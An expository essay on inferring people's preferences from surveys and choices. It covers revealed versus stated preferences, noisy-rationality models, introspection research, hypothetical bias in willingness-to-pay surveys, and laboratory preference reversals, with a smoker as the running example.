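# Inferring what people want from what they say and do, when both are biased

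## Stated, behavioural and actual preferences

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they say and do. Economists use it to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and machine-learning researchers use it to build systems that act on a user's behalf. Psychologists study the biases in this evidence, and philosophers dispute what it means to want something. They all face the difficulty that people misreport their wishes and make choices that they regret, that rest on false beliefs, or that they would have made differently if the options had been presented differently.

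Many people who smoke every day tell survey interviewers that they want to stop. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. They estimate that 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently quit for six months or more.

Her stated preference is what she says she wants in a survey, an interview or a rating, and she says she wants to stop smoking. Her behavioural preference, which economists call revealed preference, is the ranking of options that her choices imply if taken at face value. She lights a cigarette each morning when she could leave the packet shut, so this ranking puts smoking above not smoking. Her actual preference is what she would want if she were informed, free of error and had time to think it over. The story so far does not show what that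 is. It may be to stop, as she says. Or she might decide on reflection that cigarettes are worth smoking, and tell interviewers otherwise because that is the respectable answer. Whether everyone always has an actual preference to be discovered is disputed.

Even her statement is less definite than it sounds. *Associations of Cannabis Use, High-Risk Alcohol Use, and Depressive Symptomology with Motivation* reports that 33.1% of 7,044 daily smokers surveyed in 2020 wanted to quit "a lot". In the United States the share was 34.5%, about half the share that VanFrank and colleagues report for wanting to quit at all. The samples differ, since VanFrank and colleagues include people who smoke only on some days, but "yes, I want to quit" evidently covers wishes of very different strength.

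### One cigarette, three explanations

Researchers usually represent a person's preferences as a utility function (usually called a reward function in machine learning), which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a list on lined paper. Jill writes the options she likes better on higher rows and puts options she likes equally on the same row. Any numbering that rises with the rows is a utility function for her, so the numbers show only how she ranks the options, not how much pleasure they give her. She can make the list only if her preferences are complete, so that every option has a place on it, and transitive, so that if she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, she also prefers cherries to strawberries.

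A person's preference ranking leads to action only through a decision process, which is whatever turns their preferences and beliefs into actions, errors included. People make most everyday decisions using heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort, such as doing what they did yesterday or judging a danger by the cases that come easily to mind. A heuristic can produce a bias, which is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from what the person's own preferences and evidence support. For example, a smoker might judge her risk by a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. If this repeatedly leads her to underrate the danger, she has a bias.

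When a smoker lights her morning cigarette, at least three explanations fit what an observer sees. She may enjoy smoking and value the pleasure more than the years of life she is likely to lose. She may hold a false belief, for example that the damage is already done and quitting would bring her no benefit. Or she may know the facts and prefer to quit, but fail to act on that preference because the craving is immediate and the benefit is decades away.

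In Hausman's example of a false belief, Romeo takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, so taking his choice at face value would mean concluding that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet.

### Noisy rationality and what it misses

Nobody chooses perfectly, so an analyst who wants to estimate utilities from choices needs some allowance for mistakes. The most common allowance is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice: better options are chosen more often, and errors are random. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to exp(β × u(*a*)), where u(*a*) is the utility of the option and β, a number above zero, says how reliably the person picks what is better. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add to one:

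P(*a*) = exp(β·u(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·u(*b*)), summed over every available option *b*.

Suppose that not smoking is worth 1 to the woman and smoking is worth 0. With β = 1, the two terms are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, so the probability that she abstains is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. With β = 3, it is about 95%. As β falls towards zero, the probability approaches 50% but never drops below it. The formula therefore allows a person to make careless mistakes, but not to be more likely to choose the worse of two options than the better one.

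Suppose she smokes on 90 mornings out of 100. The odds are 9 to 1, so the formula implies that β times the utility gap equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β = 1, the model implies that smoking is worth 2.2 more to her than abstaining. The data fix only the product, so a different β would change the size of the gap, but smoking has the higher utility for any positive β, and the analyst concludes that she prefers it.

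That conclusion may be right. But the same 90 mornings would also come from a woman for whom abstaining is better by 1, and whose craving adds a pull of 3.2 towards the cigarette at the moment of choice, since 3.2 minus 1 is again 2.2. The formula has no place for the craving, so the analyst books it as taste. Watching her for ten years instead of a hundred days would not help; it would only make the analyst surer of the wrong answer. Noisy rationality deals well with errors that scatter, and it turns an error that repeats into a preference. (Theorists have since proved a more general point, that choices alone cannot fix how much of behaviour is preference and how much is error.)

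In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that a group's choices can be informative when individual mistakes average out to roughly zero. Their counterexample is American workers who invest retirement savings in their employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Because these mistakes tend to run in the same direction, averaging over thousands of workers does not remove them.

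### Samuelson, Sen and Harsanyi

For part of the twentieth century, many economists hoped to avoid the problem by not asking what lay behind a choice. This approach began with a 1938 article in which Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed basing consumer theory on a consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, it requires that a person who picks *x* when *y* is also on offer never picks only *y* from a menu that includes *x*. If her choices from every possible menu obey the axiom, an economist can use them to construct a complete and transitive ranking that reproduces them all.

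Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to go. Hausman thinks he wanted to remove subjective preference from economics altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that this is mistaken and that from around mid-1938 Samuelson was advocating a theory of ordinal utility, which records only the order of preferences. Whatever he intended, the axiom does not help much with the smoker. She satisfies it because she consistently chooses the cigarette every day, as we would expect whether she had a settled taste or a settled addiction.

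Amartya Sen criticised the approach on several grounds. He pointed out that the word "reveal" presupposes something inside the person for behaviour to reveal, in which case behaviour might also conceal it. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* develops this point with the case of someone who acts to hide a preference. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later went further and argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* (Osmani) takes up the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl and goes without, but would have taken one if there had been two. Formally, these choices violate the weak axiom, because she prefers nothing to an apple in one case and an apple to nothing in the other.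 But anyone who knows that she dislikes taking the last apple sees no inconsistency.

Sen's best-known objection is that economists expect too much of a single ranking, which is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually does. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The distinctions matter for inference because, as the apple example shows, a person acting on a principle can choose something other than what would please her most without making a mistake.

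The economist John Harsanyi wanted to base ethics on people's own preferences, but he needed a way to set aside the foolish ones. He distinguished manifest preferences, which a person's observed behaviour shows, from true preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he renamed the second kind "informed" and, confusingly, used "actual preferences" for those that people's words and choices indicate. In his simplest example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works. Ron's informed preference is for medicine A, which he would ask for if he knew the facts.

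In Harsanyi's view, an addict's real preference is also a matter of careful thought. If he decides on reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, then his real preference is to quit, however often he gives in. If he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, then his real preference is to continue. This test is hard to apply in practice. VanFrank and colleagues found that only 38.3% of American smokers who tried to quit used counselling or medication, but they also describe gaps in insurance cover and shortages of medicines, so a smoker who never sought treatment may still have been serious about quitting.

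### When choices mislead

According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, economists firmly agreed that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation and revealed in choice, so they could serve as a measure of welfare. Experiments and field data then showed systematic violations of these assumptions. Beshears and colleagues wrote for economists who accepted the findings and still had policies to evaluate. They use "normative preferences" to mean those that represent a person's actual interests, and name five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to them.

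Passive choice is the clearest example. At four companies that changed the default in their pension plans, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled six months after being hired when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. It is hard to believe that employees' views on retirement had changed that much. A default is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that should not matter to the person's interests. Laibson (2010), one of the paper's four economists, gave an audience three enrolment rates: 50% with a simplified form, 70% when employees had to make a choice and 90% with automatic enrolment. All three describe behaviour correctly, and he asked which was the normative preference.

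Complexity is another warning sign. Participation in a pension plan falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten funds added to its menu, even though more options shouldn't make saving less attractive. Limited personal experience also matters, because people learn from feedback and don't retire often enough to learn how to do it well. Third-party marketing helps explain why investors pay fees that differ as much as tenfold for funds that track the same index.

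The remaining condition, intertemporal choice, fits the smoker best. Beshears and colleagues give the arithmetic for an investment with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 6 one period later, and the same numbers can describe quitting. Suppose she gives half weight to everything that is not immediate. Asked today about quitting next month, she halves both sides, gets −2 + 3 = 1, and plans to quit. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so she gets −4 + 3 = −1 and smokes. Each decision reveals a preference, and the two conflict. Deciding which one represents her interests requires a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

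Beshears and colleagues set out six ways of inferring normative preferences from behaviour, all of them imperfect, but do not conclude that choice data are useless.

| Approach | What the economist does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fits a model that includes the biases, then applies explicit rules about which parameters count as preferences | Costly, and fragile if the model is wrong |
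| Active decisions | Makes people choose, with no default to fall back on | Removes only the errors that come from defaults |
| Asymptotic choice | Gives more weight to the choices of experienced people | Needs a stable setting in which people can learn |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | Looks at the central tendency of many people's choices | Hides differences between people, and keeps any error they share |
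| Reported preferences | Asks people what they want | Talk is cheap, and people use it to make an impression |
| Informed preferences | Gives more weight to experts and to well-educated choosers | Brief lessons rarely change choices, and some "education" is marketing |

Asymptotic choice has perhaps the clearest evidence behind it. New credit-card holders pay four times the fees that experienced holders do, and paying a fee one month makes a customer about a third less likely to pay it the next. So late payment did not reflect what most new holders wanted. Pension savers are a harder case because they get no monthly penalty to learn from. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Their words conflict with their actions, much as the smoker's do.

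The dependence on normative assumptions is easiest to see in structural estimation. An economist might respect people's attitudes to risk but reject their impatience, believing that only the chance of dying justifies giving less weight to the future. Households' savings imply that they discount the future at about 5% a year, while the Stern report on climate change used 0.1% for ethical reasons. An economist could not settle which figure to use by collecting more data on savings. Beshears and colleagues advise governments to recommend a course, without compelling anyone to take it, where the different measures tend to agree, and to withdraw where they conflict.

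### Rival readings of "actual"

People disagree about how to find an actual preference partly because they disagree about what one is. Harsanyi takes it to be the informed preference, which is what the person would want if they had the relevant facts and made full use of them. He still excludes some wants as spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Whether the smoker's informed preference is to quit depends on what she would make of the facts once she had them.

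On another reading, a person's actual preferences are the ones she endorses on reflection. In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing a single preference ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, a smoker can know everything about tobacco and still want a cigarette, yet would rather be someone who doesn't want one. Philosophers have developed several accounts of informed and reflective desire, and they do not all identify the same wants.

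A third possibility is that what counts is whether the outcome satisfies her once she has it. On this view, if she quits and is miserable for years, her considered wish to quit was a bad forecast. Harsanyi resisted measuring a person's good by happiness because people want real success and affection, not a convincing illusion of them. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* replies that his own argument for moving from actual to informed preferences, if taken further, supports using happiness as the measure. One reason it gives is double counting. If a mother's utility includes her concern for her son, and his utility includes his own welfare, adding their utilities counts his welfare twice.

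All of these readings assume that people have stable preferences. People's choices shift with context, presentation and the number of options, and *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes that this might mean people construct their preferences at the moment of choice. If that is true of the smoker, she may have one ranking when the interviewer calls and another when she opens the packet, with no third, underlying ranking.

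## Self-report: surveys and the limits of introspection

When an interviewer asks a smoker whether she wants to quit, her answer may be misleading for several reasons. She may not know what motivates her. She may know but give a more respectable answer. Or she may sincerely expect to refuse cigarettes next month, then smoke when she has a packet in her hand. A promise of anonymity might reduce embarrassment, but it won't correct a smoker's mistaken beliefs about herself.

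### Explaining one's own choices

The best-known evidence that people don't know their own reasons comes from a mock consumer survey. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

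In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and removed a description of the messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that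 people explain their reactions by asking what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would, and are right when the plausible cause is the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of this evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

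Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the stockings experiment shows any error. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Position determined the order in which she looked, but her rule was about quality, so she is right to give quality as her reason. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the wider evidence for unconscious influences.

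Whichever side is right about the word "unconscious", the shoppers' words are a better guide to their preferences than their choices of stockings. The shoppers said they wanted good quality, and they would presumably still have wanted it if the stockings had been rearranged, whereas their choices, taken at face value, imply a preference for whatever lies on the right. A person can accurately report what she wanted from a decision even if she is wrong about what determined it.

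### Reported weights and fitted weights

Researchers can check people's stated reasons more closely when a decision has many parts. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices and correlated them with the reported weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly.

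The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Some of this was easy, because about half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute and most of them could say which. Excluding these participants, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less good at reporting whether they had weighed everything up or used a heuristic, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Between 35% and 47% described their method fully correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Earlier studies may have made people look less self-aware than they were, because those studies assumed that everybody weighs everything up, and only 40% of these participants did.

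Participants could have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as an outsider might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them for accuracy. These observers did worse, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the original participants seem to have known something that their choices did not reveal. This would have surprised many specialists, since 147 decision scientists who were told about the home study predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

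This result is compatible with most of what Nisbett and Wilson found. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of nine sensible reasons and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would think of. A renter may know quite precisely how much she cares about the kitchen but have no idea that she favours whichever home appears on the right of the screen. There is therefore more reason to trust surveys in which people weigh the recognised features of a product than surveys in which they explain why they bought it.

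Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People's ratings of their insight did not predict their accuracy, so an interviewer can't identify reliable respondents by asking how self-aware they are. Accuracy here also means only that the report matches the behaviour. If flattering photographs lead a renter to put too much weight on kitchens, she can report that weight accurately and still end up in a home she dislikes.

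Similar evidence exists for attitudes that psychologists have often described as unconscious. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 replications in which people predicted their own results on Implicit Association Tests, which infer attitudes to social groups from response speed. Participants predicted the pattern of their results accurately in all 17.

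### What shoppers find helpful and what moves them

People may know less about which sources of information have swayed them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI-generated summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers measured a source's influence by how far the ratings moved in its direction right after participants read it.

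Participants ranked the reviews as most helpful, with an average rank of 1.33, against 2.31 for the product description and 2.36 for the AI summary. Their ranking of reviews and summaries matched the measured influence on purchase intentions in 67.4% of cases. In another 27.8%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and the reverse happened in only 4.8%.

Wang and colleagues preregistered their main experiment but not this comparison, which they call exploratory, so it should be tested again. Part of the gap could also arise even if shoppers know what influenced them. A shopper who reads a very negative summary first may lower her rating sharply, then leave it there after reading four very negative reviews. She might reasonably call the reviews more helpful because their details confirmed the summary's claims, yet the measure would attribute all the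 influence to the summary. Summaries did move ratings much more when they came first, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Asking shoppers which source had changed their minds would have tested self-knowledge more fairly than asking which had helped. The participants also were not spending any money in the experiment.

### Choice blindness

Experiments on "choice blindness" seem at first to show an extreme failure of self-knowledge. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

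Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those who mentioned something afterwards. They explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Others cited features of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile that was missing from the solemn photograph in front of them, so they had not always completely forgotten their first choice.

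A person who accepts the wrong photograph may not have noticed, or may have noticed and kept quiet. Lead researcher Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews had ruled out a fear of speaking up. Two recent studies suggest that reluctance to speak up explains more of these cases than he allowed.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computerised versions of the task, with 64 participants in total. The experimenters measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants sometimes later identified swaps that they had not reported at the time, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything. The paper presents this as conclusive evidence that people notice swaps and don't mention them. The later identifications are better evidence for this than the pupil responses, because pupils might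 widen at an unexpected picture without the person becoming aware of a mistake.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, changed the social situation instead. In their first experiment, a fake Windows error interrupted 53 of 77 students halfway through, and an actor playing the researcher came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting he didn't really know how. On the next swapped trial, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked a button to report that they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the swap after that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some people evidently trust a competent-looking experimenter over their own memory, or would rather not contradict him.

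Survey respondents are in a similar position when a form or an interviewer attributes a view to them. Their agreement is weak evidence that they hold it, particularly if they care little about the matter, as most people care little about which of two strangers is prettier. Agreeing can also change what they want later. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) induced the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected the outcome they wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action, and their later preferences changed as a result.

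### When giving reasons changes the answer

Asking people to explain a preference can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked from best to nearly worst. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain college courses made choices that matched expert opinion less closely than other students' did.

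Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that the reasons people can easily put into words are not always the reasons they like something. Someone who can't describe a jam's flavour may write about its chunkiness instead, and then rate the jam on that.

Experts may be poor judges of what a student enjoys, and the students who reflected may have discovered their own tastes. A follow-up, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), instead measured how satisfied students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had first explained their likes and dislikes were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and some weeks later they were less happy with their choice. These were small experiments on students choosing minor things, and they do not show that reflection makes decisions worse in general.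 They do give interviewers a good reason to ask which option someone prefers before asking why.

### Putting a price on goods by asking

Economists rely most on stated preferences when there is no market to observe. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues interviewed about a thousand American households for the state government. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent a similar spill, and asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it meant a one-off tax, the amount of which varied between households. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which implied a total of $2.8 billion across the country.

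The calculation behind such a figure uses the noisy rationality formula. If *t* is the price, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*·*t*))),

where *a* reflects how attractive the programme would be if it were free and *b* how much each extra dollar counts against it. Suppose 73% of people say yes at $20 and 27% at $60. Then *a* is about 2 and *b* about 0.05. Half the respondents say yes when *a* equals *b*·*t*, so the median value is *a*/*b*, or $40. Unlike the smoker's utility gap, this figure does not depend on how reliably people choose, because a more careless population would have a smaller *a* and a smaller *b* in the same proportion.

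But a consistent bias towards "yes" does not cancel out. If 1 of the 2 points in *a* comes from a wish to please the interviewer, or from the pleasure of supporting a good cause for free, the programme is worth $20 to the median household and the survey's estimate is twice the true value. The same kind of error made the smoker's craving look like a taste.

Researchers can also use surveys to put a price on a single feature. They offer people options that differ in cost and several other attributes, estimate a weight for each attribute as Morris and colleagues did, and divide the feature's weight by the size of the weight on cost. If a quiet street has a weight of 0.6 and each extra $100 of monthly rent has a weight of −0.3, a quiet street is worth $200 a month.

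Such answers have known weaknesses. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a short post on survey design, mentions that they shift with superficial changes to the question and shift too little when its substance changes. The classic example of too small a shift is a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993) about saving migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The number of birds barely affected what respondents said they would pay, which averaged about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

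Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the money is real. List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of only 1.35. Their mean was 2.6, closer to List and Gallet's figure, because a few experiments had very large gaps. The bias seems smaller still for ordinary consumer goods, for which Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, estimate an average overstatement of 21%. The bias varies too much between studies for anyone to correct a new survey by dividing its answers by a standard number.

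### Can better questions close the gap?

One remedy is to give answers consequences. Carson and Groves (2007) argue that people do best by answering honestly if they believe a yes-or-no vote may decide whether a programme goes ahead, and that they will have to pay if it does. Someone who votes yes when the programme costs more than it is worth to her may have to pay for it, and if she votes no when it costs less, she may miss a bargain. If she thinks the survey won't affect anything, she can exaggerate without risk.

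Landry and List (2007) tested this in the field with four kinds of vote. They found that purely hypothetical votes differed significantly from votes with real payment, but could not statistically distinguish real votes from those that participants knew might take effect. This is good evidence for the principle, but the principle is harder to apply in a national survey about oil spills, where respondents have to believe both that their answers will influence policy and that they will have to pay. A respondent who believes only the first part has a reason to exaggerate.

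Surveys can also follow a yes with a question about how certain the respondent is. Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) asked some people whether they would donate towards removing roads near the Grand Canyon, and gave others the chance to donate real money. Hypothetical donors outnumbered real ones, but the gap largely closed when the researchers counted only those who rated their certainty 10 out of 10. In other studies, hypothetical answers matched real payments at a cut-off of 7 or 8. Researchers find the right cut-off by comparing the answers with real payments, but there is less need for a survey where real payments exist.

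Surveyors can also warn people that they tend to overstate what they will pay in hypothetical votes. Cummings and Taylor (1999) read participants a script explaining this, and the votes then looked like real ones. When List (2001) tried a warning in auctions of sports cards, it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. A warning also gives everyone the same push downwards, including people who would have answered accurately without it. Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence across studies that corrections of this sort reduce the bias. Of the three methods, making answers consequential has the strongest case, because it gives people a reason to be accurate without telling them which way to adjust.

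### Real payments as a benchmark

All of these tests use real payment as the correct measure of value, but it often isn't. A person might value clean beaches at $50 and donate nothing because she expects others to pay for the clean-up. Her hypothetical answer may then be closer to the truth than her donation. Payments also depend on income, so a poor household that pays less for clean water than a rich one does not necessarily want it less.

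*Stating the revealed preferences of choice* (Hawkins, 2025) challenges the assumption that choices in real markets are a "gold standard" and surveys a last resort. Hawkins's example is housing. In many North American cities, most of the homes available are detached houses, so a family that would rather live in a flat near shops may buy a detached house because that is what was for sale. An economist who treats the purchase as the family's preference would recommend building more detached houses. A survey can describe the flat and ask whether the family would prefer it. Hawkins doesn't think surveys are the gold standard either, since respondents can give any answer they like, and argues that planners need both surveys and market data.

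The family may have chosen sensibly from poor options. Purchases can also be mistakes, as with the pension defaults and credit-card fees that Beshears and colleagues describe. When a survey and a purchase disagree, it makes sense to ask what could have gone wrong with each. If the buyer knew the product well and had real alternatives she could afford, her purchase probably deserves more weight than her survey answer. If she chose by default or had no alternative, her answer may be the better evidence.

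## Laboratory choice: inconsistency and attempts to correct it

A home purchase is weak evidence of a buyer's tastes if the home she wanted was not for sale. In a laboratory, an experimenter can control which options people see, describe them fully, pay out real money, and then ask about the same options in a different way. If people had settled rankings and expressed them faithfully, the two sets of answers would agree. The answers often disagree, and most of the disagreements are in the same direction.

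### One pair of bets, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

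Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. In the first experiment, 173 students made these decisions for imaginary money. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time.

Random error does not explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person had one true preference but made careless mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of true preferences and error rates reproduced the results. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since those who reversed had reported as strong a preference for the safer bet as those who did not.

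The effect was weaker but still clear when 14 students received long instructions, made every decision three times and played for real money on a roulette wheel. They reversed in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet and 11% of those in which they had chosen the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). The economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics, but reproduced it.

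Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students who had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. In one interview they transcribed, a student chose the safer bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points. He priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. Six of the eleven students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing this argument. The other two refused to change anything, insisting that both their choices and their prices reflected how they felt.

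Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, usually by too little. Safer bets need hardly any adjustment, while long shots need a lot. In the first experiment, the students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value and safer bets an average of 7 cents below. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

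### A circle of preferences or a wrong price?

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are circular, which would be a serious problem for economists because no utility function can represent circular preferences. Or the preferences could be consistent and the prices wrong. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished these possibilities by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of cash between the prices they gave the two bets.

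The student in the transcript could be offered 475 points, an amount between his prices for the two bets. If those prices are right, he should choose the long shot over 475 points, and 475 points over the safer bet. But he also chooses the safer bet over the long shot, so his preferences would form a circle. If he instead chooses 475 points over the long shot, then his price of 550 for the long shot was too high and his choices are consistent. Tversky and colleagues used their own bets and cash amounts, and sorted the reversals they observed into four patterns.

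| Long shot or cash? | Safer bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Preferences form a circle | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | Price of long shot too high | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Price of safer bet too low | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Nine in ten preference reversals come from a mismatch between how people price options and how they choose between them. Tversky and colleagues attribute this mainly to people giving more weight to payoffs when they answer in money. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people chose a smaller, sooner payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one.

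Calling the prices "too high" treats choices as the standard. The justification is that the choices agree with one another, which a single ranking would explain, but so would a bias that affected every choice in the same way. These data don't rule out the possibility that people are too timid when they choose and that their prices reflect their preferences more accurately.

More recent work suggests that loosely held preferences also contribute to reversals. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) replicated the standard pattern and found that people took longer over choices that they later contradicted. They attribute these results to noisy evaluation together with overpricing of long shots.

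### Prices built on an arbitrary number

An irrelevant number can change what people will pay even for ordinary products, so their confusion may not come only from seldom pricing gambles. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy one of the items. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

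Ariely and colleagues then used a product that people could sample in full before pricing it, a 30-second high-pitched scream played over headphones. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would need to hear noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice. An economist who saw only that prices rose with length would probably have inferred a stable dislike of noise with a definite money value.

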